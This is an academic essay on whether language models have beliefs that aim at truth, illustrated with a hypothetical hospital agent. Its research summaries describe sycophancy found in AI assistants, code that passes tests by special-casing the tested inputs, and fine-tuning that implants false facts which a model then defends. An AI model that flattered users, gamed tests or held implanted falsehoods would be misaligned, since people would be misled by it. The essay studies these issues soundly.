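Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, groups views about machine minds by whether they regard talk of a model's mental states as true, useful or neither. Under the "mindless machines" framework, such talk is false and we should avoid it. This framework includes the stochastic-parrot argument and the claim that a model is just a statistical algorithm. Shevlin replies to that claim with David Marr's point that we can describe one system at several levels. A complete description of next-word prediction doesn't by itself show that a model has no beliefs, just as a complete description of the nerve cells that respond to cold wouldn't show that people can't monitor temperature.

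The "mere roleplayers" framework treats talk of language models' beliefs as false but useful, like talk about a character in a play. It deals well with some strange outputs. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This doesn't justify concluding that it believed it had a body. Shevlin objects that an actor's performance depends on the actor's own beliefs and intentions. If a model plays a consistent character while searching for information and working with others, something has to explain how it does this.

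Shevlin favours a framework under which language models may be "minimal cognitive agents" with limited versions of beliefs and desires. He distinguishes deep mental concepts, which depend on a particular mechanism, from shallow ones, which don't. Some people report having no mental images but can still work out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say they do this without imagery, which suggests imagery is a deep concept. Belief seems shallower, since we usually ascribe it from what people say and do.

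Language models probably don't meet the conditions for belief on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, in which people acquire beliefs automatically and feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts them. Shevlin suggests that this may describe human belief well but be too narrow as a general account. Similarly, we say that both insects and vertebrates can see, even though they detect light with different kinds of cells.

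Schwitzgebel's belief* fits this third framework, as does Lederman and Mahowald's answer to the problem of new names. Bibliotechnism itself fits the mindless machines framework. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the arguments for that framework but don't go as far as Shevlin's, because they aren't convinced that models have the necessary dispositions to act.

Shevlin proposes that we describe states along several dimensions instead of treating belief as all or nothing. These dimensions include how states respond to evidence, how many inferences they support and how much emotional weight they have. He borrows the idea from Andy Egan's work on delusions. For example, a state in the hospital's agent might respond well to the clinic's note and support sensible inferences about related drugs, yet have no emotional weight and disappear when the job ends.

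Some of these differences matter more than others to the epistemic condition. A doctor who calmly remembers her patient's allergy is as aware of it as one who feels alarmed, and forgetting it next week wouldn't excuse what she prescribes today. But if the allergy never influenced her prescriptions, we would begin to doubt that she was aware of it.

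## Can a system trained to predict text have states that aim at truth?

An inner state of the hospital's agent could represent the patient's allergy and influence the agent's orders without being a belief. Many philosophers hold that belief aims at truth, so that a belief is defective simply because it is false. Developers pre-train language models to predict text, much of which is mistaken or invented. If a model's states exist only to predict text, it is hard to see how any of them could aim at truth.

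### What it means for belief to aim at truth

Bernard Williams wrote in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that "belief aims at truth". He used the remark, which Vermaire (2024) calls "rather gnomic", to explain why nobody can believe something just by deciding to. As *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* summarises his argument, to believe something is to believe that it is true. Someone who could acquire a belief at will would know that she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she could then hardly regard it as a belief. For example, a nurse can't decide to believe that a patient has no allergies, even if someone offers to pay her, though she can decide to assume it during a drill.

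Shah and Velleman (2005) say in *Doxastic Deliberation* that believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding something as true. Belief differs from the other two because it is regulated for truth and is correct if and only if it is true. Regulation concerns how a state is formed and given up, while correctness is a standard that the state can fail to meet. They argue that we need the standard of correctness to explain how people decide what to believe. A nurse who wonders whether to believe that a patient is allergic immediately finds herself asking whether the patient is allergic, rather than whether the belief would be useful.

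The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* places belief between imagination and knowledge, because a belief can be false, unlike knowledge, but is faulty if it is, unlike something imagined. In an example from Hofweber and colleagues, someone who is not the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that he is. He does make a mistake if he believes it, even if the belief makes him more confident in the kitchen.

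Language models will write from whatever assumption a user supplies. If a doctor tells the hospital's agent to treat the patient as having no allergies, it may well comply, but this shows little about what it believes, since people can also reason from assumptions. Better evidence of a belief would be a state that the instruction didn't change, such as one that still led the agent to warn the doctor about the clinic's note.

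### The training-objective argument

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pre-training has no beliefs. They grant for the sake of argument that its states represent the world, so their argument differs from the claim that such models merely parrot text. It has five steps:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, which means that being false is enough to make it defective.
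2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a trained model depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A purely pre-trained model is supposed to give each possible next token the probability that its training text supports.
4. A state inside such a model is therefore correct if it helps with these probabilities and defective if it doesn't, whether it is true or false.
5. So none of the model's states is a belief.

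The argument applies even if the model builds an accurate picture of the world in order to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a simpler, inaccurate picture might sometimes predict the text better. Medical records are a plausible example. Many people whose records list a penicillin allergy turn out not to have one when doctors test them. If a model represented all these people as allergic, the representation would be false, but it might still serve its purpose by predicting the next line of their charts very well.

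This argument may also rule out human beliefs. Natural selection favours brain states that help animals survive and reproduce, and false states can sometimes do this. *There Are No Norms of Belief* (Papineau 2013) explains belief's aim in a way that fits this history. Desires have the function of bringing about particular results, such as getting food. Beliefs have the function of helping to select actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active. They can do this only by carrying information about the environment, so their function is to fit the world. On this account, truth serves a further end in people as well. Papineau adds that such functions need not come from genes, because selection can also operate on what an individual learns during its life.

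*Still no lie detector for LLMs* similarly replies that a system may have to track the truth to achieve some other goal, and that whether language models do so is largely an empirical question. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that a state that helps by being true is still not defective merely because it is false. But we don't usually identify functions this way. A heart helps an animal survive by pumping blood, and a heart that can't pump is defective even if a machine keeps the animal alive. If a model's representation of an Othello board reduces prediction errors by matching the board, a mismatch is likewise a defect. The training-objective argument is therefore weak where a model can predict text only by representing the world correctly, and stronger in the case of the mislabelled patients, where a model does better by representing what people write.

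### Fine-tuning and the approval of raters

Hofweber and colleagues don't conclude that chatbots lack beliefs, because developers do more than pre-train them. Human raters can reward a model for truthful answers during fine-tuning. The model's states then survive partly because they contribute to truthful answers, so truth can become part of their standard of correctness. This could also happen if developers connected a model to a camera, so that its states responded to what was in front of it, or trained it on text they had selected for its truth. Text that was mostly true by accident would not be enough.

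If this reply works, it also explains why such a model ought to be coherent. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model meant to match it need not be coherent. But two beliefs that contradict each other can't both be true, so a model fine-tuned for truthfulness should not hold both. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms apply to models fine-tuned in this way, and they propose a measure of credence for such models.

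They also mention that ratings may connect a model's states to what the raters believe rather than to the truth, which weakens their reply. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) make the related point that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of task in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one task, the user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent. In another, the user questioned an answer without giving a reason, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

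They also looked for the cause in the preference model, a program that learns from human ratings which replies people prefer and supplies the reward in fine-tuning. Using a set of common misconceptions, they compared replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the mistake. The preference model for Claude 2 favoured a well-written sycophantic reply over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections with a helpful explanation usually won, but the sycophantic reply still beat them almost half the time on the most difficult misconceptions.

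The assistants in this study are now several generations old, so these figures don't measure how often current models flatter their users. The result for the preference model matters more here because it concerns what fine-tuning rewards. The preference model gave higher scores to truthful replies that made the truth easy to recognise, but it often scored agreement with the user above truthful replies that didn't.

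Whether such a reward makes truth the standard depends on what we mean when we say a model is "supposed" to do something. If we mean that its developers intend it to, truth can be the standard even though raters make errors, just as a badly calibrated thermometer is still supposed to show the temperature. But a system can acquire this kind of standard so easily that having one is little evidence of belief. The hospital's database has no beliefs, even though the staff intend it to contain only true entries and a false entry is a defect.

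If we mean instead what the reward actually selected for, some of a model's states may have the function of tracking what pleases people. Papineau thinks beliefs can serve their function only if evidence controls them, rather than what someone would like to be true. Suppose the hospital's agent wrote "no allergy found" because the doctor's message suggested he was in a hurry and hoped for a simple case. The state behind that entry would have tracked the doctor's wishes, making it a poor candidate for a belief about the patient. Another of the agent's states that tracked her age or temperature might be a much better candidate.

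### Rewards for verified answers

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one or checks a formal proof line by line. In programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Flattery doesn't increase these rewards, so they avoid the main problem with human ratings.

These checks still reward something slightly different from truth. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and receive full marks. Its code can pass the tests by handling the tested inputs as special cases, although it would fail on any others. A formal proof leaves much less room for this, since the checker accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

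The scoring rule matters too. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 0.1 chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so training favours guessing over admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess earns

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

Philosophers had to make a similar correction to the truth norm. Papineau discusses Daniel Whiting's version, that you *may* believe something if and only if it is true. This forbids false beliefs but allows people to have no opinion, whereas replacing "may" with "ought to" would absurdly require everyone to believe every truth. A reward that never penalises wrong answers leaves out the prohibition on false beliefs, so it selects for states that produce answers whether or not there are grounds for them.

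Even a perfect reward for mathematics might not make the model's state about the patient's penicillin allergy aim at truth. Selection gives a function to the states it acts on, and no program checked this patient's allergy during training. If the model uses the same general mechanisms to evaluate evidence in algebra and medicine, its states about patients might acquire the same standard as its states about mathematics. If it uses separate mechanisms, the hospital's agent could have beliefs about prime numbers but only belief-like states about people. Developers could reduce this doubt by also training the model on medical cases with confirmed outcomes.

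### Must a believer follow a norm?

Camila Hernandez Flowerman reaches a more negative conclusion in *AI, LLMs, and the Normativity of Belief* (2026). She distinguishes philosophers who deny that there are any norms of belief from "mere constitutivists", who accept a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and "normativists", who think it has more force. She argues that if either of the last two groups is right, language models can't have beliefs or intentions. Since she traces this to the models' structure, better rewards would not be enough to give them beliefs.

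Whether a system trained to predict text can have states that aim at truth depends largely on what it means for a norm to govern a belief. If it means only that the belief is correct when true, there seems to be no reason a machine's states couldn't meet this condition, and Hofweber and colleagues think that some do. Papineau argues that those who build a norm into the nature of belief need a stronger condition, that the believer is aware of the norm and has some inclination to conform to it. He compares this to chess, where someone who cheats a little is still playing, but someone who ignores the rules altogether isn't.

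On this stronger reading, we would have to ask whether the hospital's agent is sensitive to a norm of truth. It can write that chart entries ought to be true, and it may correct a false entry when a nurse points it out, but if it changes true entries just as readily when someone complains, it is following a different rule. *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that a being committed to a norm deserves praise for complying with it and is, other things being equal, blameworthy for violating it. Without the commitment, compliance is mere conformity and deserves no praise. On this view, if the agent isn't committed to accuracy, it is no more to blame for a false entry than a thermometer is for a wrong reading.

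Papineau himself denies that belief has any norm of its own. He agrees that people often ought to seek the truth, but he thinks the reasons are always moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. Doctors, for example, have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, but that duty doesn't require a special norm of belief, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't require a special norm of driving. He sees nothing wrong with a false belief when nothing is at stake, as when someone is mistaken about the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn and keeps the opinion to himself.

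To support this, Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers", who have states whose function is to track the truth and which, like beliefs, respond to perception and guide action. But the community has no general requirement that these states be true, and its members aren't sensitive to any such principle. Papineau thinks a schmeliever with a false state violates no norm unless a moral, personal or aesthetic reason favours truth.

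The example also bears on the epistemic condition, although Papineau doesn't use it that way. Suppose a schmeliever gave a patient penicillin while schmelieving that it could kill the patient. The schmeliever would be as aware of the danger as any believer, and we would want to know why she went ahead. So even if Flowerman is right that language models lack beliefs, awareness may not require belief. It would matter more if the models' states didn't track the truth or didn't guide what the models did.

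If Papineau is right that false beliefs are wrong only when some ordinary value is at stake, a doctor's false belief about an allergy is wrong because it endangers a patient he has a duty to protect. An AI system without moral duties could have the same false belief without doing anything wrong, so it would not be to blame for having it.

### Speech without concern for truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater deny that chatbots are trying to get things right. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), they follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They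 also object to calling its errors "hallucinations", because the word suggests that it normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time. Mizrahi likewise calls language models "bullshit machines".

The description fits a purely pre-trained model best. In *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (2024), Sarah Fisher replies that language models can bullshit, by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable safeguards can prevent this. Whether the hospital's agent was bullshitting would then depend on how it produced its entry. If it searched the records and wrote "no allergy found" because the search returned nothing, the entry was mistaken, but the agent was not indifferent to the truth. If it would have written the same words whatever the search returned, it was bullshitting.

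Indifference to truth doesn't excuse people. If a doctor writes "no allergy found" without checking and has no idea whether it is true, he isn't lying, but we would blame him severely because he knew others would rely on the entry. A machine, however, can produce soft bullshit without having any attitude toward the people who rely on it. We could fairly blame a hospital for using such a system to keep records. The system itself would be closer to blame if it produced hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead, but we need at least as much evidence to attribute an intention as to attribute a belief.

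*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends a more radical view, that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. On this view, "no allergy found" wasn't a statement, so it couldn't be a false one, and the agent would have nothing to answer for. The paper accepts that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs. But people can also gain false beliefs from them, as the nurse did, so we still have to ask who let her rely on the chart.

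### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives truth a larger role. He credits chatbots with many beliefs and a single desire, and he adopts Dennett's intentional stance partly to give the models the benefit of the doubt. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the wedding of the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also answered that he wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial, it answered that the wedding was in Paris, and Frankish accepts that some of a model's responses can't be interpreted this way.

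*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives more systematic support for ascribing beliefs this way. It treats a belief as a hidden state that each output reflects imperfectly. A single such state was enough to reconstruct the most capable models' behaviour across 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of answers or decisions, with accuracy above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

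Desires are harder to ascribe. Frankish argues that people inform and warn each other because they are social creatures with needs, while a language model has no needs that communication could satisfy. The simplest interpretation is that it wants to play the "chat game", in which a player must give replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The user can suspend the rule of truthfulness by asking for a story, but a chatbot that gives a false answer to a factual question has made a bad move, as a chess program does when it blunders.

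Frankish concludes that chatbots don't assert, advise, warn or apologise. This limits what we could hold them to account for. When a doctor tells a nurse that a patient has no allergies, he gives her his word, and she can resent him if he was careless. On Frankish's account, a chatbot hasn't given its word to anyone. It also can't lie in the usual sense, which requires asserting something one believes to be false. Frankish adds that chatbots have no interests we could appeal to in order to get them to regulate themselves, so we will probably have to control the people who build and use them.

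Frankish's argument depends on chatbots doing nothing but chat. He considers whether we could also interpret people as merely playing the game, and replies that their speech is connected with much other behaviour, which we can't explain without ascribing more desires to them. The hospital's agent also does more than converse. Frankish could insist that it still has no needs. But if it wrote "no allergy found" because the pharmacy releases penicillin only when the chart contains those words, the entry was a means of getting the drug to the patient, which would be hard to describe as just a move in a game.

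## How coherent, stable and action-guiding are the belief-like states found in models?

If engineers found a state inside the hospital's agent that tracked the patient's allergy, they would still need to know whether it was consistent with the agent's other states, stayed the same when the wording changed, and affected the orders the agent issued. Researchers have tested language models for all three properties, though mostly with statements about geography, baking and physics.

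### How a probe works

The main tool is the probe, which researchers also used to recover the board from Othello-GPT's activity. To build a probe for truth, they collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They run the model on each statement and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes. Then they train a simple classifier, the probe, to separate the activations for true statements from those for false ones, giving it the activations and the labels but not the sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

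The classifier is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A real layer has thousands of activations, but suppose there were only two, with the values 2 and 1 for the statement "This patient is allergic to penicillin". If the probe had learned the weights 1.5 and −1 and the constant −0.5, then s would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe would give a probability of about 0.82 that the statement is true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if statements whose activations lie further along it tend to be true.

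A successful probe shows only that the activations carry information about truth, so we need further tests before we call what it has found a belief-like state.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should mark statements correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
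- Coherence: it should not mark both a claim and its denial as true, it should give the same result when someone rephrases a claim, and it should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model should draw on it, as people draw on beliefs, in working out what to write.

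A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. Most true statements in a test set are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. Azaria and Mitchell trained highly accurate probes, but their statements contained no negations. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on LLaMA 30B with negated statements added, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

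Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other. Burns and colleagues trained probes without any labels, using the constraint that exactly one of a claim and its denial should be true. But a consistent work of fiction is also coherent, and so is a record of what most people believe, so such a probe may track one of those rather than the model's own belief-like states.

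Uniformity mainly helps researchers, who want a probe trained on statements about cities to work on statements about patients. A state that registered whether a sentence contained the word "not" would be perfectly uniform but unrelated to truth. A model might also track truth in different ways for different subjects, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. They report weak evidence that models do track truth this way. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for affirmative statements about cities could differ from the direction for negated ones.

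Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. Suppose someone who wants to stay dry asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. However, a state can affect the output without working as a belief does, for example if the word "penicillin" in the clinic's note prompted the order. To rule this out, we would have to know how the model combines its beliefs with everything else, and nobody has a good general account of that. A model that aimed to inform people and one that aimed to deceive them would both benefit from true beliefs but use them very differently.

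Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on two kinds of activation: the residual stream, which passes information from layer to layer, and the output of single attention heads, the components that draw on earlier tokens. Large models did well on accuracy and on use, since shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did next. Probes trained on varied data also found truth directions that held across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes from one dataset on another. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only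 that a state play certain basic roles.

A state that meets several criteria is less likely to be a coincidence than one that meets only the accuracy criterion, so it gives representationalists better evidence of belief than the early probes did. It is weaker evidence for those who accept the rationality constraint, because they care most about coherence.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think such methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes. Researchers can find only the concepts they look for. Probes on Othello models, for example, give very different results when they classify squares as black or white than when they classify them as the current player's or the opponent's. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests that models have two truth directions rather than one, a general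 direction and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Friedman and Duede point out that if one of these directions went mostly unused, models would differ significantly from humans psychologically.

Their main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. In Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Accepted claims guide what people say and do, can concern any subject and have to fit together reasonably well, so a state of acceptance could meet all four criteria. Philosophers distinguish the two on the grounds that belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

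The hospital's agent may have accepted that the patient had no allergy, without believing it, because it had a routine order to place. Engineers could test this by keeping the records the same and raising the stakes, for instance by adding that the patient was frail and that a reaction would kill her. They would have to check the agent's answers as well as its orders, because a doctor with a credence of 0.1 in an allergy might also switch drugs for a frail patient without changing her mind about how likely the allergy was. If the agent's answer to "Is she allergic?" also changed without new evidence, it had probably only accepted that she wasn't. This would weaken its excuse, just as a doctor who suspects an allergy but writes "none" to finish the paperwork can't plead ignorance.

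Friedman and Duede want researchers to keep using probes but combine them with demanding tests of how a model behaves in many different settings. Dispositionalists will welcome this, because they think behaviour is a large part of what belief is. Representationalists can follow the same advice but treat the behaviour only as evidence about the inner state.

### Reading credence off next-token probabilities

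Hofweber and colleagues' measure of credence requires no probe. Hofweber and colleagues begin with the probability that a model's next token is "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?", where p stands for any claim. This figure is too low, because the model might also agree by writing "yeah" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, which gives as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, which gives ds(p). The model may also avoid the question, perhaps by writing that an AI can't discuss such matters. They therefore leave everything else out and take the share of assent:

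cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

They call this link between assent and credence the Minimal Assent Connection. Phrases such as "I am quite sure that p" don't count as assent, because they also describe the model's own confidence. A rational model would write such a phrase only if its credence was high. Researchers can test whether a model does this only if they measure its credence separately from its use of such phrases.

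Suppose the hospital's agent gives these probabilities:

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Anything else | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that this patient is allergic to penicillin? | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7 |
| Is it the case that this patient is not allergic to penicillin? | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 |

The two credences add up to 1.3. The definition allows this, because Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm that credences ought to meet, not as part of what a credence is. To justify the norm they use the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy. For each claim, we take the difference between the credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), square it, and add up the squares. If the patient is allergic, the agent's score is

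(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45

and if she isn't, it is

(0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65

Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would score 0.405 if she is allergic and 0.605 if she isn't, so they are more accurate either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. A system that aims at truth therefore has a reason to make its credences coherent.

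Incoherence also makes Beckers's definition of responsibility hard to apply. The agent's credence in the allergy is 0.7 if we use the first question and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if we use the second. Suppose again that penicillin sends 10 in every 100 allergic patients into shock, and that the other antibiotic does this to 5 in every 100 patients. With a credence of 0.7, the agent's probability of shock from penicillin is 0.07, which is above the other drug's 0.05, so the agent chose the drug it took to be more dangerous. With a credence of 0.4, that probability is 0.04, so the agent chose the drug it took to be safer.

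Requiring perfect coherence of models would be too strict, since people don't achieve it either. Herrmann and Levinstein think human beliefs are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and they apply the same standard to models. By that standard, a model could have beliefs even if its credences on one question added up to 1.3 instead of 1, provided that most of its other credences fit together.

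The measure assumes that a model's answers are sincere. Hofweber and colleagues say that it captures only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie. Even when a model isn't lying, its answers can fail to match its inner states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict future events. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Probes on the intermediate activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air were substantially better calibrated than the models' own forecasts.

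A representationalist might conclude that the model's real credence is the one decoded from its activations. But a probe trained on known outcomes may combine the information in those activations into a better forecast than the model itself ever made. An interpretationist would use whichever number better predicted the model's behavior.

### Revision and drift

If a person updates her credences by Bayes' theorem, she can't expect to become more confident. New evidence might raise or lower her credence, but the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must equal her present one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests for it by having language models generate a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question. The models' own answers provide no new evidence, so the probabilities the models assign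 should on average stay the same.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. If it happens to answer A, its probability for A rises to 0.9, and if it answers B, that probability falls to 0.3. The average is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

so the model tends to become more confident in A merely by answering. *From Drift to Coherence* found drift of this general kind early in the series. Once the hospital's agent had written "no allergy found", it might likewise treat its own entry as a further reason to think that there was no allergy.

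An incoherent model may be irrational, or it may only be reproducing contradictions in its training text. To separate these explanations, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence they could control. Hofweber and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report that the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They take this as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models. Methods for updating a trained model's beliefs did much worse, falling far short of how an ideal Bayesian agent would update.

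But these methods change the model's weights from outside, which Hofweber and colleagues don't regard as the model rationally changing its mind. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model can revise a state in response to evidence it gets during a task, as Helton's account requires.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

To learn what it takes for a model to believe something, researchers have tried to give models new beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Some of these were fairly plausible, such as an invented news event. Others were subtle technical errors or plainly absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

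- Prompting: they put the most convincing of 20 prepared texts into the model's instructions.
- Mechanistic editing: they changed the particular weights that seemed to store the fact.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning: they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then measured what they call belief depth. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. The belief should also affect its advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and even its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. The model should still hold the belief after reflecting on it and after hearing objections. Finally, its activations for the claim should resemble its activations for facts it had already learned.

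Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompting and fine-tuning both led the model to apply most of the false facts in tasks and indirect reasoning, but only fine-tuning produced states that lasted under pressure. In one test, the instructions told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned one usually kept it, except for some of the most absurd facts, and often tried to convince the other model. Slocum and colleagues also had a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reason at increasing length, up to about 1,200 tokens, and it held on to its implanted facts about as often as it did with shorter reasoning.

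The prompted model behaved much as Friedman and Duede would expect of a system that accepts a claim without believing it. It used the claim in its work but dropped it when asked what it really thought. Yet standard truth probes classified the prompted falsehoods as true, just as they did the fine-tuned ones, so the probes alone did not detect the difference that appeared in the debates.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes, using Llama 3.1 8B, to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine truths. These probes detected most of the false facts but not the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. Even when a probe detects a false fact, the model may still believe it. The probes seemed to rely partly on how surprising the synthetic documents sounded, and a person can remember finding a fact odd and still believe it.

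This experiment is most useful to dispositionalists, because generality and robustness closely match Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. For most of the facts, the fine-tuned model had roughly the required pattern. One exception was the inverse cube law, which the model used to solve physics problems but correctly identified as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text. Schwitzgebel would probably call this an in-between case. Philosophers who think human beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations call up different and even conflicting ones, could say the model believed both that the law is true and that it is false.

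Slocum and colleagues count a model's resistance to argument in the debates as a sign of deep belief. Helton might disagree, because on her account a state that no evidence could change is not a belief. But the model's failure to revise doesn't show that it was unable to. People also hold on to discredited beliefs, as Stich's participants did after being told that their scores were invented. The warning given to the model was vaguer than theirs, since it didn't identify the false belief. Slocum and colleagues didn't give people the same tests, so we can't tell whether the model or a person resists correction more.

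### Facts that a model reads in its instructions

The hospital's agent learned about the allergy from its input, not from training, so the results for prompting are closer to its case. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train models to believe facts given this way. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each time placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the same place and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. They found similar trends with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

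The original model scored low largely because it almost always cited the prompt when it went along with a fact. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But a doctor who says "According to the clinic, she is allergic" may fully believe it, and a careful doctor would mention the source. A low score therefore doesn't show that the hospital's agent lacked a belief about the allergy.

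The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words those activations make more likely. When the original model processed answers that took a false fact from the prompt for granted, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than when the prompt contained no fact. In the specially trained model, the lens showed no difference between false and true facts in the prompt. This supports the view that the training changed something inside the model as well as how it talks, but the change was limited. When a user asked if the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the specially trained model backed down more often than a model fine-tuned on that one fact.

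Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on facts without citing the prompt, which raised some of its scores. They warn that this also makes the scores less trustworthy, because a model can learn to talk as if it believes something without believing it. Any behavioural test has this problem when developers train a model to pass it. The problem is serious for dispositionalists only if the training produces the right behaviour in the test and not elsewhere. If it produced the whole pattern of behaviour associated with the belief, dispositionalists would say that the model had acquired the belief.

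Most of these experiments use facts that contradict what the model already knew. A note about an unknown patient's allergy does not, so if the hospital's agent ignored the note, this was probably not because it already had a contrary belief about the patient. The note is more like the news from after a model's training that Slocum and colleagues and Sutradhar and Roger also used. With such news, Sutradhar and Roger's model tended to attribute what it said to its prompt.

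### Do models act on what they say?

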